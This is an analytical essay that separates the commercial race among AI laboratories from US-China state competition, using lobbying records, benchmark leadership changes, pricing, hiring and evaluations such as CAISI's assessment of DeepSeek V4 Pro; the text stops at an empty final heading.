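# Commercial races among AI firms and AI competition between states: how to tell them apart

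## Two competitions and why they are described as one

Companies that build artificial intelligence are in a commercial race for customers, revenue, investment, staff and technical leadership. Interstate competition is between governments, over the security, income and influence that AI may bring. Politicians, executives and journalists often describe both as a single "AI race" between the United States and China. The two overlap because they involve the same companies and chips, but they have different competitors and goals, and different people could stop them. Anyone judging a subsidy, a chip sale or a request for lighter regulation needs to know which competition is at issue.

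### The players

An AI laboratory is a company that trains models at or near the best current capability. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. The main American laboratories are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, made by its DeepMind division), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, also known as SpaceXAI (Grok). Their main Chinese counterparts are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and Tencent. Several of the Chinese firms release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the models.

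Training and running models takes compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. The American firm Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips, and Google and Amazon also design their own. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. China's chief alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. Anthropic's paper on US-Chinese competition, *2028* (2026), cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's in total processing performance. Cloud firms such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Alibaba own data centres and rent out compute. Some companies have more than one role. Google and Alibaba also train models, and Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

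In the competition between states, the White House sets American policy, and the Commerce Department administers export controls, which ban sales to named countries or buyers or require a license for them. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, buys and deploys AI systems. In China, the Communist Party directs policy through bodies such as the State Council, the country's cabinet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, its top economic planning agency.

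### Five questions that separate the races

| Question | Commercial race | Interstate competition |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes? | AI laboratories, including several from the same country | Governments, above all those of the United States and China |
| For what prize? | Customers, revenue, investment, staff, technical leadership | Security, national income, influence over other states |
| By what means? | Better models, lower prices, hiring, fundraising, buying compute | Export controls, subsidies, public purchasing, military adoption, diplomacy |
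| Who bears the loss of falling behind? | The firm's shareholders, lenders and employees | The population, including people with no stake in any AI firm |
| Who could agree to stop? | The firms, as far as competition law allows, or a government that binds them all | Governments |

Five large American laboratories compete for the same customers under a single national government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who writes on technology and politics, describes the industry today as "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", a description that mentions no country.

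The prizes in the commercial race are easy to identify. Karpf notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a $30 trillion market. Governments' goals are less clear. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that a race needs a finish line and that this contest has none. Anthropic wants the United States far ahead, but it makes the same point about the word "race" and expects an ongoing contest for advantage.

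Sources also disagree about whether Beijing and Washington have the same goal. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks). The initiative focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. Anthropic counters that the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Both accounts could be right, because a government can want to lead in industrial use of AI without pursuing AGI. If so, the two states' goals only partly overlap, and a gain for one need not be an equal loss for the other.

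Firms and states compete by different means. A laboratory can cut its prices or raise money. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised over $1 billion in Hong Kong at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. A laboratory cannot forbid a foreign rival to buy chips, but the US government can, and it has broadly restricted Chinese access to advanced chips since October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) discusses those controls alongside American spending on domestic capacity and China's own state-backed industrial policy. A firm that would profit from such measures has to persuade a government to adopt them, which partly explains why firms talk about nations so much.

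The losses also fall on different people. When a laboratory falls behind, its owners and staff bear the losses, while its customers switch to a better product. Anthropic fears that a Chinese lead would bring attacks on American infrastructure, a worse military balance, and repression that no longer needs human enforcers. These would harm people who have never invested in an AI company or bought its products. They are forecasts, and nobody knows how large the losses would be, but they differ in kind from a fall in revenue.

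The last question is perhaps the most useful in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities rather than delaying the release of finished models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) grouped the necessary steps by who would have to consent. A single company can admit outside evaluators on its own, and Anthropic promised to do so. Limits on the rate of progress need agreement among the laboratories of democratic countries, and Amodei conceded that some forms of agreement are legally difficult without government support. Only governments can negotiate with Beijing. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) could cite one such deal, a US-Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents.

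The objections to his plan can be divided in the same way. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* attacked it as a scheme to shelter incumbents from newcomers. Some Chinese engineers made much the same complaint. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote that those who already have resources can withstand a pause and those still building a career cannot, according to Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo* (2026). Any challenger could make this complaint if the market leader asked it to wait, though Zhang's nationality makes it sound like a Chinese position in the competition between states.

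### One sentence, two speakers

An AI company might say "we must not slow down or China wins". OpenAI came close in March 2025, when the White House science office was collecting proposals for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for relief from the 781 AI bills it had counted in US states that year, and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It wrote that if Chinese developers had that freedom and American ones did not, America would effectively have lost the race.

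The claim depends heavily on whom "we" covers. If OpenAI alone slowed down, other laboratories would pick up its customers, and several of the likeliest are American. OpenAI would lose, but the United States' position might hardly change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view of some scholars that the race to AGI is mostly between American firms. If a law slowed every American laboratory at once, the claim would be stronger, because no American rival could make up for the delay. Even then it would be true only if the delay were long and Chinese laboratories were close enough to take advantage of it. OpenAI was asking for rules that cover the whole industry, so it is fair to read "we" as all American laboratories. Its submission still lacks an estimate of how many months of delay a state law or a copyright licence would cause.

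On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent his commanders a memo setting out an AI strategy. The Department of War's copy (2026) opens with a quotation from Executive Order 14179, President Trump's order on American AI dominance. OpenAI had opened its submission with the same sentence. Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". According to the fuller extract in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend.

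Here "we" means the armed forces, and soldiers and the public would suffer from a defeat. "Slow down" also has a different meaning. Hegseth was concerned with how long his department takes to certify software, share data and put tools into use. His remedy, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes it, includes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not written into law. An army could make all of these changes with existing models. A reader can therefore accept the ministry's case without accepting the company's, because the ministry's sentence gives a laboratory no reason to train its next model sooner.

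People often use "we" to mean either the firm or the country without intending to blur the two. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who had moved to Anthropic, told senators in December 2025 that "we are also competing" to shape the global AI ecosystem. Here "we" could equally mean the company or the country (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had kept the two competitions separate earlier that year when he wrote about the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. He set aside whether it threatened companies like Anthropic and discussed only what its success meant for export controls and democratic nations.

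### How a company contest becomes a national one

The two competitions are described as one partly because researchers who survey the field assign each model to its maker's country. The Next Web (2026), citing the Stanford index, reported that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, and that private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The most quoted figure in the index is the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model, which was 2.7% in March 2026. The American model was Anthropic's, according to Stanford HAI. If OpenAI had made the same model, the national gap would still have been 2.7%, but OpenAI would have led the commercial race instead of Anthropic. Counting by country is reasonable for some purposes, such as tracing where researchers work, but it doesn't show competition between firms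 in the same country.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, traces the confusion to the structure of the market in *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay for the university's Bennett School. Frontier AI is an oligopoly, a market dominated by a handful of companies. Their competition for market share is close to a zero-sum game, since one firm can gain share only if another loses it. Coyle thinks it is misleading to project this rivalry onto the United States and China, though tempting because the leading firms are American and Chinese.

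Coyle considers the projection misleading because countries relate to AI differently from the firms that sell it. She classes AI with electricity and telecommunications as a general-purpose technology, one that raises output wherever people apply it. Market shares always add up to 100%, but growth has no such limit, and a country can gain from a model that a foreign company built. Every national AI system also depends on parts and services from abroad, and about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components. She thinks the arms-race picture does most harm to "middle powers" (OECD and middle-income countries other than the United States and China). It presents their decision as a choice of sides, when they need to find out where they are vulnerable and what they do well.

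Coyle offers the oligopoly point as one possible explanation, alongside the real and growing rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and she does not try to measure how much each contributes. Her argument is strongest on income, because security is more often relative. A better tool for breaking into computer networks, for example, is worth less to a state whose rival has it too.

Firms themselves also present the two competitions as one, and did so before ChatGPT. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg prepared talking points for his 2018 Senate testimony warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. OpenAI's 2025 submission is the fullest example. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it, with at least one supporting every proposal. The requests included federal protection from state laws, copyright rules that favour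 training, tax credits and loans for data centres, public guarantees of demand, and faster government purchasing. In one passage, OpenAI treated the same countries as both a sales territory and a sphere of American influence. It defined the "total addressable market", a sales term for everyone a firm could conceivably sell to, as the whole world minus China and its few allies, and urged Washington to bring as many countries as possible onto American systems.

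Firms invoke competition with China to support conflicting policies. Anthropic invokes it to ask for tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In the summer of 2026, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, appealed to American competitiveness in defence of open models, according to Dagens PS's *AI-vd:n*. Each position suits the business of the firms that hold it. This does not make any of them false, but an appeal to China cannot show which is right. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists what firms gain when economic and security goals are merged: government patronage, protection from regulation, and a status as too strategically important to fail. It also notes that American chip sellers are an exception, because export controls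 close a huge market to them, so the same language can both help and harm their business.

Officials in both parties repeat the formula. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that a country behind on AI will be behind everywhere. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds that such remarks share an assumption it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building this technology.

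It is uncertain how far the officials learned this from the firms. Transformer's article stresses lobbying, campaign money and the movement of investors and executives into government posts. It reports that Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", and that an official later concluded this was a sales pitch. But in the same year China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which American defence circles could read for themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the article, goes further, concluding in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. His claim does not dispute the ordinary rivalry over chips, exports and weapons.

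Chinese commentary also merges the two races. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026 and American officials refused one, the state tabloid Global Times treated the two positions as a single effort to contain China. Ma Jihua, one of the analysts interviewed in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), combined the two contests when he explained the firms' motives. He said they talked of slowing down to put pressure on China and keep competitors from closing the gap. He also said each firm wants the others to slow down while it keeps going, a motive that would apply between any two companies, American or not.

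### The case for treating them as one

Some people think it is accurate to describe the two competitions as one, because states now depend on a few companies for a technology with military uses, which makes a laboratory's position part of its country's position. Anthropic, which gives the most developed version of this argument, says that when a model acquires a new ability in targeting or in finding software flaws, the government that controls it can deploy it within weeks. It adds that the Chinese military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, the Communist Party would have had first use of it. American practice lends the argument some support. Annett and Giordano's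 *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the Department of War's plans to run commercial models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks.

The argument is a strong reason to count laboratories among the means by which states compete, particularly when a single firm has a new and dangerous ability. It helps less with the other four questions. A government that can buy from five laboratories depends on the group rather than on any one of them, so it loses little if one falls behind. Its dependence also does not change what the firms compete to win, or give any company the power to sign an arms agreement. Anthropic itself lists four fronts of the US-Chinese competition: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranks capability first, but allows that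 China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, which depends partly on what governments do after the laboratories have built them.

Nvidia's case shows how closely a firm can be tied to its government, and the limits of that tie. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) relates that Nvidia's board dismissed the chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and reinstated him 11 days later, after what the board described as input from senior levels of the US government. President Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. Yet the commentary opens with Huang testifying to Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, while by the commentary's account $10 billion worth of the company's restricted chips had ended up with Chinese competitors and the Chinese military.

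## Working out whom an AI laboratory is racing

A laboratory that warns of losing to China is making a claim about who its rivals are, and outsiders can check it. Competition authorities reviewing a merger make a similar check by asking where a firm's customers would go if it raised its prices. The share of departing customers who would go to a particular competitor is called the diversion ratio. If a laboratory raised its prices and lost 100 customers, 60 of them to Google, its diversion ratio to Google would be 60%. AI laboratories rarely disclose such precise data, so analysts must rely on indirect signs.

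| Sign | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose releases the firm answers, and how fast | Which competitors affect its timetable | Whether the rival prompted the work, since developing a model takes months |
| Whose prices it matches | Which products it thinks buyers would switch to | Rivals it fights on quality while holding its price |
| From whom it hires | Whom it competes with for staff | Whom it competes with for customers, and whether visas or security rules keep it from hiring abroad |
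| Whom it names in share prospectuses, annual reports and internal alarms | Whom managers worry about when they address investors or their own staff | How much each rival matters, since lawyers list every plausible one and leaks are partial |
| Which customers leave, and for whom | Actual switching, the nearest thing to a diversion ratio | Customers who use several suppliers at once, or who leave quietly |

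Speeches to legislators are not in the table, because a firm loses little if it names the wrong rival in one.

### What American laboratories do

In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved staff from research and other departments onto new AI products. He was protecting Google's search engine, which earned most of the company's revenue and might lose users to chatbots.

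OpenAI declared a code red three years later, after Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on 1 December in a memo that reached the Wall Street Journal and The Information. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Both alarms concerned another American company and a product with paying users or advertisers.

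An earlier code red at OpenAI does not fit this pattern. Altman told the Big Technology podcast later that month that the company had declared it in 2025 in response to DeepSeek. He also said code reds were fairly frequent and low in stakes, so a single one is weaker evidence than the name suggests.

Close release dates are better evidence about whom a firm watches than about why it does the research, because a laboratory can time a launch to respond to a rival but can't build a model in a week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. The timing looks like a direct reply, but Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months and that the alarm had helped without determining the date. By the standard of close timing, OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other closely. They released new models on the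 same day in February 2026. The Signal (2026), a daily AI newsletter, reported that at the start of September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 within hours of an OpenAI announcement about its forthcoming model, Astra.

Similar prices also suggest that the American firms compete with one another. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged developers $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, the same as Google's standard rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all priced their ordinary consumer subscriptions at about $20 a month.

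The competition for staff was more expensive. In June 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people received offers on that scale. Mark Zuckerberg's memo introducing Meta's new superintelligence group listed 11 recruits, all of whom had worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. According to press accounts, seven had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. The bidding was between American firms, though the American and Chinese governments would both like to have these people.

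Annual reports and prospectuses are useful evidence because a company can be sued for misleading investors in them. Microsoft's annual report for 2024 named OpenAI as a competitor, although Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest outside investor. The report listed Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all American companies, as competitors to Microsoft's cloud AI business, along with open-source products in general. This is a supplier's view of the whole market, though, and a laboratory's own prospectus would be better evidence of whom that laboratory fears.

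Public information is thinnest on customers. One useful source is Cursor, a coding program whose users can choose among models from different companies. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites Cursor data from 2025 in which the most used model changed nearly every month and no laboratory led for long. Programmers evidently find it easy to switch. They are probably an extreme case, since a Cursor user can change supplier from a menu, while a bank that has built a model into its systems has to test the replacement first.

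### How often the record has changed hands

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, which charts the same data, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Epoch lists each model's company, country and release date, so readers can count how often the best score passed from one firm to another.

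OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record for 352 days from March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 more models took the record and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, which is true of models but not of companies. In seven of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. In the other ten, OpenAI lost the record to another company five times and regained it each time.

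| OpenAI lost the record to | On | OpenAI regained it with | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | o1-mini | 84 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | o3 | 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | same day |

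The number of passes depends on two choices. The first is whether to count the same-day exchange of February 2026, without which the total falls from ten to eight. The second is whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, took the record from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani reported at the time that it had, by 161 points to 160. But GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.29 to 161.00 in the table accompanying Epoch's analysis of lead times, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests. If Fable 5 did lead, that adds an eleventh pass, and OpenAI's return to the top with GPT-6 Astra in September adds a twelfth. Globaia also counts 12 changes between laboratories, up to a record score of 174. "About a dozen" is therefore right on the fullest count, and the lowest defensible total is eight.

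No company outside the United States made any of the passes. The highest-scoring Chinese model in the table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.19 in May 2026, when the record was 161.29. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere never came close to the record.

All ten times the record changed hands up to June 2026, it passed between OpenAI and either Anthropic or Google, which makes this a contest among three companies. Meta and xAI never held the record, although both competed with OpenAI. Meta was bidding for its researchers, and xAI's Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, a month after OpenAI had retaken the lead with o3-pro. Many of the margins are small. Epoch ranks models by its best estimate alone, and its range of uncertainty for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170. A more cautious reader could treat several of the changes as ties. That would lower the total and make the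 three leaders look even closer together, but it would not put a Chinese firm in first place.

A count of records covers only the most capable models, regardless of price, so it can miss a competitor that takes many of a firm's customers without ever setting a record.

### What Chinese laboratories do

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory selling at home mostly competes with other Chinese companies. They compete hard on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens of input. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, undercut it within ten days. On 21 May Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%, and within hours Baidu made two of its models free. Tencent followed the next day. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that July that he had based the price on costs and had not meant to start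 a price war.

Before the 2026 Lunar New Year, the same firms competed for consumers with giveaways. Reuters reported that Alibaba had set aside 3 billion yuan, about $430 million, to attract people to its Qwen app, while Tencent and Baidu ran smaller campaigns.

The Chinese laboratories' releases cluster too. In Epoch's table, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all released new models in the three weeks to 16 February 2026. Moonshot and Alibaba both released models on 20 April, four days before DeepSeek released V4. Among the Chinese models that Epoch has scored, the lead changed companies about seven times from November 2025 to May 2026, more often than the overall lead did. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu each held it at some point. The margins were again small, often a point or less.

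Staff move between AI companies within China and between the United States and China. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, went to lead AI development at the phone maker Xiaomi. Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher, and made him its chief AI scientist.

The prospectuses that Zhipu and MiniMax published for their Hong Kong share sales suggest that the two companies have different rivals. Zhipu compared itself with other Chinese companies, claiming second place among the country's developers of general-purpose language models, with 6.6% of the market by 2024 revenue. MiniMax reported that more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. One of its main products is Talkie, an app for conversations with invented characters, whose best-known competitor is the American company Character.AI. American firms are therefore everyday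 commercial rivals for MiniMax. The rankings in such prospectuses may be flattering, because the company selling shares pays the consultants who compile them and can choose a market in which it does well.

The Chinese firms also have different aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have turned Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, who lists these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration, which means putting AI into machines such as robots. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that these aims suit Chinese laboratories because China has plenty of industrial data and manufacturers to sell to, whereas a laboratory with fewer advanced chips and less capital would be unwise to bet everything on ever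 larger models.

This is the industry's general direction, but some of its leaders talk quite differently. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*.

### Is the race to AGI an American one?

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues that the companies racing towards AGI are mostly headquartered in the United States. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he describes the strong version of the race as assuming that AI speeds up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He considers such a turning point plausible, but he objects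 to the belief that China is running the same race.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave the evidence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods will probably not be enough to reach it. They also saw no sign of a large state project to build it. The race to AGI continued, they wrote, but "it is being run between U.S. companies".

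Most of this evidence concerns the Chinese government, while the conclusion concerns companies. A ministry can be indifferent to AGI while a laboratory in the same country is trying to build it, and Liang has said that AGI is DeepSeek's goal. The thesis therefore also has to address what Chinese firms can do as well as what they want, and the support for this step is decent. An article in Transformer, which draws on research Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, notes that Chinese laboratories invest a fraction of what their American counterparts do and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. The record table is also consistent with the thesis. The claim is best read as being about which firms are at the front and spending the most, and on that reading it holds up.

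*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone is yet in a race to AGI, though it acknowledges that the rhetoric has moved in that direction and that some people believe a race has begun. The code reds lend this view some support. When Altman thought Google was overtaking him, he told his staff to improve a consumer product. But revenue from that product also pays for research, and a firm may pursue customers this year in order to build AGI later. An observer can see the competition for customers directly but has to infer a race to AGI from budgets and statements of intent.

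The best evidence against the thesis comes from cheap open-weight models. According to Asia Society, the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 were within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price to developers. Some buyers have switched. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen and made little use of OpenAI's latest models in its live service because others were faster and cheaper. One well-known customer doesn't establish a diversion ratio, and American laboratories have so far kept many buyers at prices several times higher. For those buyers, the Chinese models are not yet a close substitute, but buyers who need only an adequate model can realistically choose either an American or a Chinese supplier.

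American laboratories have also responded to Chinese releases. DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Altman welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward, and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. But he had said in December that o3-mini would come out at the end of January, so its date is weak evidence of a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI's open-weight models are better evidence. In August 2025 the company released two language models under the name gpt-oss, the first whose parameters it had published since 2019. Altman told CNBC that one factor in the decision was that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that Chinese models had shifted OpenAI's choices on open source, so they don't deny the rivalry in this part of the market.

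OpenAI competed with Alibaba and DeepSeek by giving away a model that Epoch scored below OpenAI's best. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.55, below the 144.95 of the open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had released 11 days before. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. It kept GPT-5's parameters private and sold access to the model in competition with Google and Anthropic. A ban on American open-weight releases could therefore send many users to Chinese models, whereas delaying only OpenAI's flagship probably would not.

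## Judging what a model release means for a country

Commentators often call a new model's release a national victory or defeat. Five questions help check such a claim. They are best asked in this order, because there is little point in working out what a country gains from a capability that nobody has confirmed.

1. Has anyone other than the developer measured the score? A laboratory can choose to publish only the tests on which its model does well.
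2. How long is the capability lag, meaning the time between one country's best model reaching a level and another country's best model reaching it? The best model may be one that a laboratory has built but not released.
3. Can the home government use the model, or keep other countries from using it?
4. Whose chips does the model need, both for training and for serving users?
5. Who earns the revenue?

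### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1 and published R1's parameters under a licence that allowed commercial use. It charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

The most repeated number was a training cost of about $6 million, which came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It explained in the paper that this covered V3's final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries. DeepSeek later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research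 firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The $6 million is therefore comparable with the cost of one American training run, not with an American company's budget. American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train a model, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so DeepSeek's saving was large but far less than a hundredfold.

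On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he added that cheaper AI would be a good thing. The Sputnik comparison is poor, because the Soviet state launched that satellite in 1957 on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads, whereas R1 came from a private company and any American could download it.

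A fall in share prices is not the same as a loss of national strength, though people often confuse the two. Nvidia's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and it fell in January because they feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. Shares in Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper AI, rose on the same day. Nvidia's shares passed their January peak by the end of June, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion, even though R1 was no worse a model than it had been in January.

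Independent measurements confirmed that R1 was very good. Stanford HAI found that it briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. Epoch AI scored R1 at 139.33 on its capabilities index and OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out 11 days later, at 141.00, with overlapping margins of error.

OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. Comparing only released models when R1 came out would therefore have missed most of the American lead. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch scored that version at 146.76 on its index. By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed that score. The lag was therefore at least eight months from o3's release, or almost a year from its announcement, although the announced and released versions were not identical. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, so launch dates can overstate or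 understate the lag.

R1 looks even less like a national victory on the remaining questions. The Chinese government could use the model, but could not keep it from anyone else once DeepSeek had published the parameters. DeepSeek had trained it on American-designed chips. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers by the end of January, so American firms earned some of the revenue.

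In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that the models lagged American ones in performance, security, adoption and even cost, but that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models. R1 had hurt American laboratories' pricing and won users for Chinese models, which is a serious commercial result, but it had not ended the American lead.

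### The CAISI estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions. One, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The results depended heavily on the benchmark.

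| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton mathematics contest, 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning, non-public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs, non-public (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI combined such results using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, as it would for students and exam questions. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of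 solving. CAISI converts scores into months by plotting the scores of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates.

CAISI belongs to the department that administers export controls on China, outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model at DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. CAISI's eight-month estimate is much better evidence than the developer's two.

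### Why estimates of the gap differ

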